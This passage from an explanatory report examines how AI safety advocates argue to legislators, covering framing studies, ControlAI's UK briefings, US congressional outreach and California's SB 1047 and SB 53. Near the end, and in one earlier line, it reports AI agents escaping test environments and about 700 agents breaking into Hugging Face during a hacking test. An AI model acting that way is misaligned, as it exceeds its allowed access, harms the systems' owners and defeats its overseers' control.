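But Kalla (2018), in *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, found that most state legislators don't care about learning public opinion and so misjudge what their constituents want. Both findings can be true if legislators seldom look for polls but use a poll when someone shows it to them before a vote.

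This might explain why 80% support for AI rules in national polls persuades so few officials. Legislators can't learn from a national poll what their own district thinks, and the poll is usually about regulation in general. A district poll on the audit bill, delivered in the week of the vote, would be more like the New Mexico experiment. But the New Mexico legislators moved towards whatever their constituents wanted, so an advocate who commissions such a poll has to be prepared to find that the district doesn't want the bill.

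### Good news, bad news and uncertainty

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, ran experiments with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank on how people change their minds when they see the results of studies of development programmes. Before seeing any results, policymakers had higher expectations of the programmes than researchers and practitioners did. They were also more certain of their expectations, although they said they knew less about the programmes. After seeing results, participants changed their minds more when the news was good. They paid little attention to confidence intervals, the ranges that show how uncertain an estimate is.

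If officials read estimates of AI risk in the same way, an official who reads that audits are worth "$540 million, with a range from $40 million to $2 billion" might remember only the $540 million. This makes it tempting for an advocate to use a shaky estimate, but it is also a good reason not to, because an opponent may later tell the official that the figure was a guess.

The preference for good news that Vivalt and Coville found may not apply to warnings about AI, because they studied beliefs about whether programmes work, while a warning about AI is about a problem. Politicians seem to react differently to news about problems. Helfer and Van Aelst (2020) showed invented news reports to Dutch and Swiss politicians and asked whether they would take political action in response. Politicians in both countries reacted more to negative coverage. Presenting a report as investigative journalism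 didn't have the same effect.

The two countries differed in which reports prompted action. Dutch politicians, who all run in a single national district, reacted to reports on subjects they specialised in. Swiss politicians, for whom competition between parties matters more, were more likely to pick subjects that suited their party's profile. After an AI incident, advocates might therefore approach the technology specialist in the Dutch parliament, but in Switzerland the party that campaigns on security.

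### Does linking to familiar benefits work?

Climate campaigners have linked their proposals to jobs and health for much longer than AI safety advocates have linked theirs to similar benefits. Research on these climate co-benefits is the closest available test of the strategy, and its two best-known results appear to contradict each other.

*Co-benefits of addressing climate change can motivate action around the world* (Bain et al., 2016) reports a survey of 6,196 people in 24 countries. People were more willing to act on climate change if they believed that doing so would bring economic and scientific development or make their community more caring. These beliefs predicted action about as well as the belief that climate change is important. The pattern was similar among people who weren't convinced that climate change was real, which is encouraging for advocates facing sceptical officials.

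In the same year, Bernauer and McGrath published *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*. In two survey experiments with 1,675 people in total, they varied the reason they gave for cutting emissions. Some people read the usual argument about climate risks, while others read about innovation and green jobs, stronger communities, or better health. None of the alternatives reliably won more support than the usual argument.

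Bain and colleagues asked people what they already believed. Someone who likes climate policy for other reasons may assume that it also creates jobs, in which case the support came first. Bernauer and McGrath instead changed what people read, which gives better evidence of cause and effect, but a short text may not change what anyone believes about jobs. People who become convinced of a co-benefit may still support the policy more. If so, advocates have to prove the co-benefit, because merely mentioning it in the opening paragraph won't do much.

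For AI, this favours co-benefits that an advocate can demonstrate. An official can check that the Illinois bill makes developers address the security of unreleased weights. The claim that audits will win customers abroad is harder to check, which makes it more like the sentence about green jobs.

Linking a rule to an outcome people already value might influence officials more than the public, because officials have to explain their votes to colleagues, donors and voters. They may welcome a respectable reason for something they were already willing to do, and the argument about transparency seems to have provided one in Idaho. Survey respondents lose nothing by supporting or opposing a policy, so surveys of the public can't detect this effect.

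### Making a distant risk feel close

Another approach is to keep the original risk and make it more vivid. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports a trial of this approach with parents. Some read a factual climate report, while others read a message, personalised in some cases, that AI had written in the voice of a person from the future. Among 1,654 participants, neither the personalised nor the unpersonalised messages increased support for climate policy or willingness to donate by a statistically significant amount compared with the factual report. The same was true when eight policies were analysed separately. As with the state legislators and their emails, stories did about as well as information.

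Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, had more success when participants helped write a story in which a policy risk had come true for them. An AI system began each story using the participant's answers to questions about their life. The participant then continued it, with the system suggesting the next few words whenever they paused. Other participants read an expert's story about the same issue or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

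One experiment, with 1,007 Americans, was about science funding. Participants imagined waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut the grants that train specialists. The other, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites. Both risks reach people through several steps, as the risks in an AI audit do.

In both experiments, writing the story made the risk feel closer than reading the expert's version did, and the effect was almost the same size in each. Writing made much difference to people's views on policy only in the satellite experiment, where the average participant who had written a story was more supportive than about 70% of those who had read one. For science funding, the figure was about 56% (50% would mean no effect), and the difference in support between people who wrote the story and people who wrote about something unrelated wasn't statistically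 significant.

Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect on satellites because the issue is less polarising. They changed the policy questions between the two experiments, from two scales to seven detailed ones, which may explain part of the gap. People who knew little about the subject tended to change more in both experiments, though the evidence was less consistent for satellites.

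Frontier AI audits probably resemble satellite security more than climate policy, since most people have never thought about them and have no party position to defend. That may change as AI becomes a campaign issue. A committee chair is unlikely to do a writing exercise, but an advocate could adapt it by asking the chair to talk through the first day of a power cut in the district, including which hospital has the oldest generator and whom the chair would call. No one knows whether this would work on someone who hears such pitches every week.

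### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics say that messages about catastrophic AI risks draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions, about existential risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI, while a comparison group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers.

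Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms didn't consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. In the third experiment, which was larger, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference well within the range of chance. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

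This is good evidence that reading a few headlines about extinction doesn't make the public stop caring about discrimination. It is weaker evidence about officials, because people answering a survey can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, while a committee with time for only one hearing on AI has to choose. A hearing on loss of control could displace one on hiring software even if every member cares about both.

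Longer messages may have larger effects than headlines. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at a Harvard event that combined a talk on existential risk with a two-sided conversation. The audience's median estimate of the risk from advanced AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%, and 96% of respondents agreed afterwards that the risk should be a global priority. People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their views more, as in the experiments with the As-If Machine.

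But there was no comparison group, and the audience was unusual because they already thought there was an even chance of an existential catastrophe when they arrived at the book talk. Some may also have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. Campaigners who count how many lawmakers sign up after a briefing also lack a comparison group, so they can't tell how many would have signed up without it.

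### What nobody has measured

The missing experiment would vary only the argument for a single rule, such as a yearly audit. Some officials would hear about the power grid, others about competitiveness, and others about losing control of AI. Researchers would then record who cosponsored or voted for the bill. Without this experiment, claims about which argument works best on officials rest on evidence from clicks, from bills about veterans and college grants, and from surveys of people who don't make laws.

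Knowing what officials do after they agree would be just as useful. For example, those who back audits only to protect the grid may trade away the provisions on loss of control. To find out, researchers would have to follow the amendments, ideally for more than one session, because counting cosponsors wouldn't reveal this. They could also compare how often officials still take an advocate's calls after a frightening briefing and after a mild one.

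Comparing arguments experimentally is difficult in large part because it requires so many legislators. Suppose 10% of legislators would cosponsor an audit bill after one argument and 15% after another, a gap as large as the effect of Zelizer's briefings. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 680 legislators per argument, or 1,360 in total, and Congress has only 535 members. Briefing that many state legislators for 15 minutes each would take 340 hours of meetings, plus travel, and their states would all need to be considering much the same bill. That could happen if enough legislatures take up copies of the Illinois law in the same year.

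## Should advocates state catastrophic risk plainly or start from familiar concerns?

Some advocates who fear that people could lose control of AI open with that risk when they talk to officials. Others start with a problem the officials already work on, such as cyberattacks, and bring up the worst outcomes later or not at all. No experiment has compared the two approaches, so most of the evidence comes from advocates' accounts of their own meetings.

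### Briefing British lawmakers on extinction

ControlAI, the campaign group behind the British polls on AI rules, starts with the risk of human extinction. It believes superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost everything, could cause that outcome, and it wants governments to prohibit it. García Martínez briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians for the group between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were in the House of Commons, a similar share were in the House of Lords, and the rest were in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. At first she looked for parliamentarians interested in AI, but writing to the others worked better than she expected.

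She begins by showing a parliamentarian a one-sentence statement from 2023, which calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, and the list of people who signed it. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most respected scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If she opened by asserting that AI could cause extinction, the parliamentarian would ask how, and she thinks a campaign group's policy adviser lacks the authority to make that case alone. Once the parliamentarian wonders why people who build AI would sign the statement, she explains how developers train models and how little they understand the models they produce.

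She then asks lawmakers to publicly support ControlAI's own statement. One in three of those she met did, although people had told the group at the start that none would accept such strong wording. García Martínez trusts signatures, introductions and offers to host events more than praise, because parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor that the meeting wasted their time.

Some of them suspected that company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investors. She answers that Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, and that some company employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out too. These examples are fairly good evidence that the warnings are sincere, though they could still be mistaken.

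García Martínez suggests asking parliamentarians who trust a company's board to stop anything too dangerous whether boards always work perfectly. Hardly anyone would say yes, but a board that sometimes fails might still stop most dangerous projects. An advocate would do better to cite a real case in which a board knew about a danger and let the project continue.

Others were defeatist. They asked how governments could manage something as powerful as AI when they hadn't even managed to get videos of suicides off the internet. She replies that this is why governments should act now, since nobody can uninvent a technology after its release. That explains the urgency, but it doesn't show that governments would do better this time. It might help to add that keeping a video offline requires a regulator to catch every copy that any of millions of users might upload, whereas only a few companies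 can afford to train a frontier model. This answer will get weaker if training becomes much cheaper.

A staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" That objection was common in early 2025, but it is harder to defend now that AI agents have escaped test environments and broken into real companies' computers.

### What the signatories signed

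ControlAI's statement is milder than its campaign. It first reports that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It then credits specialised AI with helping to "boost growth, innovation, and public services" and warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". Finally, it asks Britain to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems.

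The sentence about extinction only repeats what other people have said, so a lawmaker who doubts the risk could sign honestly. The signatories themselves assert that superintelligence threatens security, which is one of the familiar concerns. The signatures are therefore better evidence that lawmakers will sign a statement containing a warning about extinction than that they believe the warning.

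Politicians who take up the cause mix their arguments in the same way. In January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, opened a debate on an international moratorium on superintelligence and thanked ControlAI for its support. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, he warned of biological weapons that could end all life on earth, but he also called himself "no Luddite" and praised what AI could do for the economy. He also appealed to competitiveness, saying that Britain's early rules on embryo research had given it an advantage in that field and that leading on superintelligence could do the same. Ben Lake, a Welsh MP, likewise called AI a potential "engine of growth" before warning of an existential threat (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*).

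PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, likewise tells its volunteers to connect their request to each legislator's priorities and committee work (its *US lobby guide* lists questions to research beforehand). So even the advocates who state catastrophic risk most plainly use familiar concerns, and they differ from other advocates mainly in insisting on mentioning extinction as well.

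### How impressive is the campaign?

By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed, 93 of them at Westminster, according to a forum post by lgonza and a co-author. Of the lawmakers who met ControlAI and hadn't already supported it, 48.5% went on to sign, up from about a third a year earlier. ControlAI may have improved its pitch, or the news may have become more alarming. Supporters may also have introduced the group to like-minded colleagues, as García Martínez asks them to do after every meeting.

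The 48.5% rate excludes people who signed without a meeting. ControlAI held a little over 160 meetings, so the rate accounts for at most about 80 signatures. The other 45 or so came through routes such as email, and five to ten came from an email campaign by constituents.

According to the same post, ControlAI was among the fastest and most efficient of nine British campaigns. Counting all 125 signatories, it recruited about 94 a year, twice the rate of Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill. But the Commons decides whether most bills pass, and only about half of ControlAI's Westminster signatories sit there. The table therefore compares recruitment of MPs alone, using the post's figures. The People's Pledge campaigned for a referendum on membership of the European Union, and the Big Ask for a climate law.

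| Campaign | MPs recruited | Time | MPs per year | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | about 46 | 16 months | about 35 | about 3 |
| Zero Hour | 192 | about 5.5 years | about 35 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | about 12 months | about 87 | 3–5 |
| The Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | about 118 | 10–20 |

By this measure, ControlAI did no better than Zero Hour and much worse than the other two. The comparison is a little unfair to ControlAI, because the Big Ask only needed MPs to sign a parliamentary motion, and the People's Pledge had Boris Johnson's signature within ten days. ControlAI began with no contacts and a subject that few MPs had heard of. Its results are good for a small team, but less exceptional than lgonza and the co-author suggest.

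Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that works with ControlAI. They disclose this and say that ControlAI could comment on their draft, and they end by recommending that donors give ControlAI more money. A more basic limitation is that none of the eight campaigns was about AI, so the comparison can't be used to judge whether ControlAI would have gained or lost supporters by talking about cyberattacks instead of extinction.

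Lawmakers' signatures also don't guarantee legislation. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to back a bill banning superintelligence. The government answered that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills from individual members rarely become law without the government's help (Mondaq, *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*).

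ControlAI has had little access to the ministers whose help it needs. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its allies, and roughly one with ControlAI. They acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because ControlAI chose to brief backbenchers and meeting companies is part of a minister's job. Even so, if the campaign never produces a law, the reason may be whom ControlAI reached and who lobbied against it, rather than how plainly it stated the risk.

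### Working with what governments already want

Whittlestone, who advises a British think tank on AI policy, describes three routes for advocates whose governments have lost interest in AI safety. They can try to raise interest by making better arguments to officials or the public. They can take the level of interest as given and look for policies that reduce AI risk while serving another goal. Or they can draft policies for when interest returns. ControlAI's briefings are an example of the first route, and a pitch to an energy committee about the power grid is an example of the second.

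Her examples of policies that genuinely serve another goal include government monitoring of AI, preparation for crises, and technologies that defend against AI's risks. AI could help scientists develop vaccines faster, which would offer some protection if someone used AI to engineer a pathogen. A minister who only wants a bigger biotechnology industry would get what advocates promised even if no such attack came.

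Each of her examples gives a government or an industry something new, and none restricts what developers may do. A minister focused on growth may gladly pay for vaccine research but has no growth-related reason to keep a company's best model off the market. Advocates who believe that only a ban or a pause can prevent catastrophe therefore have to persuade officials of the danger itself, while those who believe that testing, audits and stronger defences would achieve most of what is needed can make considerable progress without doing so. Much of the disagreement about how to talk to officials comes from disagreement about which rules are necessary.

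Whittlestone would like advocates to follow all three routes at once, with different people working on each. This is sensible, but the same official may hear from several of them. An official who has just met someone who wants to ban superintelligence may find a request for an annual audit moderate, or may suspect that the audit is the first step towards the ban, and nobody knows which reaction is more common.

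### Meetings in Washington

*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* is a dialogue between two pseudonymous writers, Orpheus and hath, about the 50 to 70 meetings Orpheus held with staffers in May and June 2023. Orpheus was working on projects at the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the statement García Martínez later showed to parliamentarians. He told staffers he was focusing on global security risks from advanced AI. His list of dangers included loss of control, but he seldom made it the main point.

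Orpheus had expected some staffers to dismiss extinction as science fiction. Instead, many could see how AI might threaten global security, and some were already worried about it. But the worried ones often didn't plan to do anything and were just glad that someone else was thinking about it. About one office in ten was considering writing a bill or taking a central part in someone else's. He counted roughly four staffers who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help with legislation.

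If Orpheus's meetings were typical, disbelief is a smaller problem than the fact that nobody considers the danger their job. Saying "extinction" more often won't solve that, but a draft bill might help. Staffers kept asking Orpheus for one, and he concluded that people take an advocate with a draft more seriously.

Orpheus said he would put more emphasis on loss of control and superintelligence if he held the meetings again. He felt that other AI policy people in Washington discouraged directness, and one prominent person had told him not to hold the meetings. He accepted that some policy people would lose influence if they said everything they believed, but thought their caution had gone too far. He didn't try a plainer pitch, so his regret isn't evidence that one would have worked. He was also visiting at an unusually good time, when staffers badly wanted to learn about AI and few offices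 had made up their minds.

He has since gone further, arguing that officials now know AI matters for national security, so an advocate gains little by telling them. They usually respond to a dangerous new technology by making sure their own country develops it first. That makes sense if the main danger is an enemy getting ahead, but not if the technology might escape its developer's control. An advocate who uses the security argument without explaining loss of control could therefore encourage a faster race. Orpheus still advises people to argue from American interests rather than from what would be best for humanity, so he wants advocates to state the danger plainly and explain how it threatens the United States.

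Loss of control is also easier to mention than it was in 2023. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He also mentioned jobs and growth. An advocate who raises loss of control with a British civil servant is now repeating a point the prime minister has made. This doesn't show that ControlAI persuaded him, since he pointed to his talks with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies.

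American politics is less settled. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that warnings from company heads and others have grown louder, but that President Trump resists anything that might hold back the industry. ControlAI has nevertheless briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025.

### The Center for AI Policy

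Before ControlAI arrived in Washington, the Center for AI Policy had spent about two years campaigning there openly against catastrophic risk. It drafted a model law that would have required frontier developers to get a licence and have independent auditors evaluate their models. Each year it also published a list of smaller measures it thought Congress might pass, such as whistleblower protections. Its public briefings covered subjects staffers already dealt with, including education and jobs.

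The centre held more than 400 meetings with congressional staffers. Congress didn't adopt the licensing law, but three congressional offices accepted changes the centre suggested to their draft bills. One change gave a safety office more powers. Three bill sponsors also cited the centre's support in press releases. Its former staff admit they aren't sure how much difference they made.

Its executive director estimated that a typical staffer might have 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. If that is roughly right, starting with a familiar concern has a real drawback, because a staffer who spends 15 of those minutes on deepfakes has little time left for loss of control. The director also found that Republican staffers in 2025 were waiting to hear the Trump administration's position and were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risk. An advocate's choice of opening argument would not have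 changed the administration's position.

The centre closed because it ran out of money. Former staff blame themselves for hiring too quickly and disagreeing about direction, and donors for demanding more proof of success from advocates than from researchers. Some donors feared that advocacy would entrench bad policies or make AI safety a partisan issue. None of this shows how officials reacted to plain statements about catastrophic risk. But the centre's donors weren't prepared to wait, and a group needs patient donors if it asks for laws that Congress isn't ready to pass.

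### What each approach puts at risk

An advocate can honestly start with a familiar concern, because any one-page brief has to leave things out. But it is dishonest to claim a benefit that the rule doesn't have, or to let the official believe that the stated reason is the only one.

Suppose an advocate persuades the chair of an energy committee to sponsor an audit bill by talking only about the power grid. A lobbyist for an AI developer then shows the chair the advocate's website, which is mostly about human extinction. The chair may still think the grid needs protecting but will wonder what else the advocate left out. The advocate could have prevented this by saying, "We also worry about people losing control of these systems, but you don't have to agree with us about that to want this bill." Nobody has measured how often officials feel misled this way. Still, most groups publish their motives,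 so an advocate shouldn't count on keeping them secret.

The reason advocates give for a rule can also change what the rule says. Idaho's bill lost its requirement for unbiased software once its supporters stopped arguing about bias. The effect is subtler in ControlAI's bill to ban superintelligence, which the group drafted around national security. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can neutralise, subvert or get around the relevant human authorities.

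A similar American bill is worded closer to the fear behind both proposals. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* explains that the bill would ban AI that surpasses people's mental abilities in most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The American definition would cover a system that was better than people at nearly everything but had no apparent way to defeat the British state, and the British definition might not. But the British wording might cover a specialised hacking system that could disable the police's computers, although nobody would call that superintelligent. A security justification can make a rule broader in some places and narrower in others, so advocates need to check the definition against the danger they have in mind.

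One risk of speaking plainly is that the official hears only one side of an argument among experts. In the Lords debate, Lord Strasburger cited reviews that put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 5% to 20%. Lord Tarassenko reminded the house that the AI scientist Yann LeCun thinks superintelligence is a long way off. A list of alarmed signatories is a fair way to show that serious people are worried, but it doesn't show how many others disagree. An advocate who criticises softer messages as misleading should mention the disagreement too.

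Warnings that include dates can also damage advocates' credibility. In September 2026, an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned and said that people building superintelligence believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Lake and Miotti both repeated his warning in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. If 2030 arrives without a catastrophe, that won't prove the danger was imaginary, since Coxon said only that it could happen. But many officials will have forgotten that qualification, and advocates will have to explain it before officials listen to their next warning.

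A frightening message can also make the available remedies look useless. Miotti, who runs ControlAI's campaign, writes that merely slowing progress towards superintelligence "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". An official who believes him and thinks a worldwide ban is impossible has no reason to act. Several peers were close to this position. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, agreed that the danger was real and called a moratorium highly desirable, but she didn't think it possible in the short term while President Trump was in office. Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable.

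Even so, Neville-Jones wanted companies to report what they were doing with AI and undergo audits, and Tarassenko asked the government to consult on legally requiring developers to open their models to safety testing. They were responding to a debate about superintelligence, but they supported measures like those that other advocates promote by talking about hospitals and power stations. An advocate who speaks plainly about catastrophic risk may therefore want to have such a measure ready for officials who accept the danger but reject the ban. The advocate would also have to explain how the measure reduces the danger, because a yearly audit can seem inadequate after a warning about extinction.

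### A test for an honest link

Advocates can check whether a familiar argument is honest by asking whether they would still defend the rule if the reason they are giving were the only one. For example, someone who wants audits because they worry about losing control of AI can imagine learning that this is impossible. If the risk of attacks on the power grid would still justify the audits, the argument is honest.

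In the made-up example of a national audit rule, the benefit to the grid alone was worth $135 million a year and the audits cost $50 million. An advocate who believes those figures passes the test. The sceptic expected an eighth of the benefit, or about $17 million for the grid. An advocate who privately agrees with the sceptic should not tell the energy committee that the grid is reason enough for the bill.

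Some familiar benefits are clearly too weak to justify a rule. Hardly anyone would defend audits of catastrophic risk as a way to save jobs or create work for auditors. An advocate can still mention a small benefit like these, provided the official doesn't come away thinking that it justifies the rule. Whittlestone's vaccine example is much stronger, because faster vaccine development would be worth paying for even without AI-engineered pathogens.

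Advocates can easily pass their own test by making generous estimates. A stricter test is to imagine that the official offers a better way to achieve the stated purpose. Suppose the energy chair replies that spending the same $50 million on the grid's own defences would prevent $200 million in losses, compared with $135 million from the audits. An advocate who cared only about the grid would accept, so one who still prefers the audits has another reason and should state it then.

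The test doesn't protect the parts of a rule that the stated reason never covered. An advocate can be honest throughout and still see the chair trade away the section on loss of control, the part that mattered most. To have any chance of preventing this, the advocate has to tell the chair before bargaining starts that the section must stay, and explain loss of control as the reason.

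## Which arguments and events moved actual bills?

California has come closest to testing how much the text of an AI safety bill matters. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener. A year later, he signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener on frontier models. Because the sponsor, governor and subject were the same, the difference in text is the first explanation to consider for why only the second bill became law.

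### SB 1047 and SB 53

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to send safety plans to the state attorney general, undergo outside audits and keep the ability to shut their models down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held developers liable if a model they controlled harmed the public. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen these developers.

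Wiener defended the bill as a matter of public safety. GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill* quotes him calling the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations. Opponents talked about competitiveness. The eight Democratic members of Congress, for example, wrote to Newsom about the state's "innovation economy". Nancy Pelosi and other prominent California politicians were nervous about antagonizing big technology companies, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

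Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but his main objection was to the bill's design. The bill regulated models based on how much money and computing power went into them. He argued that smaller models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". It also applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting. Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

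SB 53 requires much less than SB 1047 would have. It drops the audits, the shutdown requirement and the new board. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and the law protects employees who disclose serious risks. The attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies that don't comply.

SB 53 still picks out developers by computing power, a criterion Newsom had criticised, and adds a revenue threshold of $500 million for the more detailed disclosures. If the computing threshold had been his decisive objection, he would probably have vetoed SB 53 too. More charitably, he may have minded a crude threshold less when the duties attached to it were light. Either way, the lighter duties seem to have made the bill acceptable.

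Wiener tailored the new bill to win Newsom's support, according to Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025). Newsom had set up an expert group after the veto, and in June 2025 it recommended transparency requirements and whistleblower protections. Wiener could draw on that work, so the bill Newsom signed was based on advice he had requested. Anthropic also backed the bill, and Jack Clark said it balanced public safety with continued innovation, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). Newsom signed it even though other companies spent millions of dollars on a last-minute campaign against it, as GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reports.

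The argument for the bill changed along with its text. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California, 2025) presented the law as a way to "both boost innovation and protect public safety". That may have helped, but Newsom could say it only because Wiener had removed most of what the industry disliked. The liability provisions in SB 1047 would have been much harder to describe as a boost to innovation.

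### New York, Utah and Colorado

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, was considering a similar bill, the RAISE Act, when Newsom signed SB 53. An early version required independent audits, but the final law has no yearly audit, uses definitions close to California's and sets much lower fines than lawmakers first planned. Here too, a frontier bill survived after lawmakers brought it close to a law already signed in another state.

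Utah's HB 286 shows that light requirements may not be enough. The bill, proposed by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, covered developers above the same computing threshold as California's SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes duties much like those in the California law: a public safety plan, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers. The bill also required a child protection plan for large chatbots that minors could be expected to use. It combined frontier rules with one of the most popular causes in AI policy, and it cleared a House committee without dissent.

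On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate. It had a Republican sponsor, modest duties and a child-safety provision, but these did not outweigh opposition from a Republican president. In June, Fiefia, the bill's sponsor, beat the sitting state senator in the primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. There is no evidence that AI decided the race, but the bill evidently hadn't destroyed his support among Republican voters.

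Federal pressure may also have weakened Colorado's 2024 AI Act. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the US Justice Department both sued over the law. Before any court ruled, Colorado's governor signed a replacement that lacked many of the original safety and testing requirements, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

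### The attempts at preemption

The technology industry prefers one national standard to 50 state ones, and since 2025 its allies in Washington have tried several times to override state AI laws. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. Congressional Republicans tried again that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. On 11 December, President Trump used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

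The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. A lawmaker who doubts those assumptions has little reason to believe most of the savings, and the estimate hasn't led to a law so far.

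Opponents of preemption often argued that it would make citizens less safe. When Trump signed his order, the Governor of California's *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025) warned that the order threatened laws protecting the public, "including children and seniors". That argument was true, but a later compromise showed that more was at stake.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state rules for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states objected. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the Frontier Act. It left states free to protect minors but barred them from placing new duties on AI developers in the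 areas that matter most for catastrophic risk, which are risk transparency, independent audits and incident reporting. Child protection may have survived for several reasons, including its popularity, but an advocate who had opposed preemption only to protect children would have had no argument left against this bill.

### From the Hugging Face attack to the September warnings

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents running on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack began in an internal test of the models' hacking ability, and the test used an unreleased model. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 agents had taken part.

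Two days after the disclosure, House members introduced two bills on frontier models. One was the Frontier Act, which came from a draft its sponsors had published in June, so the attack did not prompt them to write it. The other was the AI Kill Switch Act, by Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Its thresholds, reporting deadlines and scale of penalties would have been hard to write in two days, so Lieu and Moran had probably started before the disclosure. The attack seems to have opened a policy window for proposals that were nearly ready.

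The pressure on Congress grew in the second week of September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who had argued against European-style regulation, was then negotiating a safety bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. People with knowledge of the talks told Semafor that Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motive for the talks (recounted in LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

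This is the best evidence so far that a plain warning about extinction can move officials who don't usually favour regulation. It comes from anonymous sources, though, and in the same week OpenAI was urging congressional offices to "act now" and Thune and Klobuchar were reviving a bill they first introduced in 2023. The warning also didn't guarantee an equally strong bill. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared the negotiations would let the industry police itself, according to Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*.

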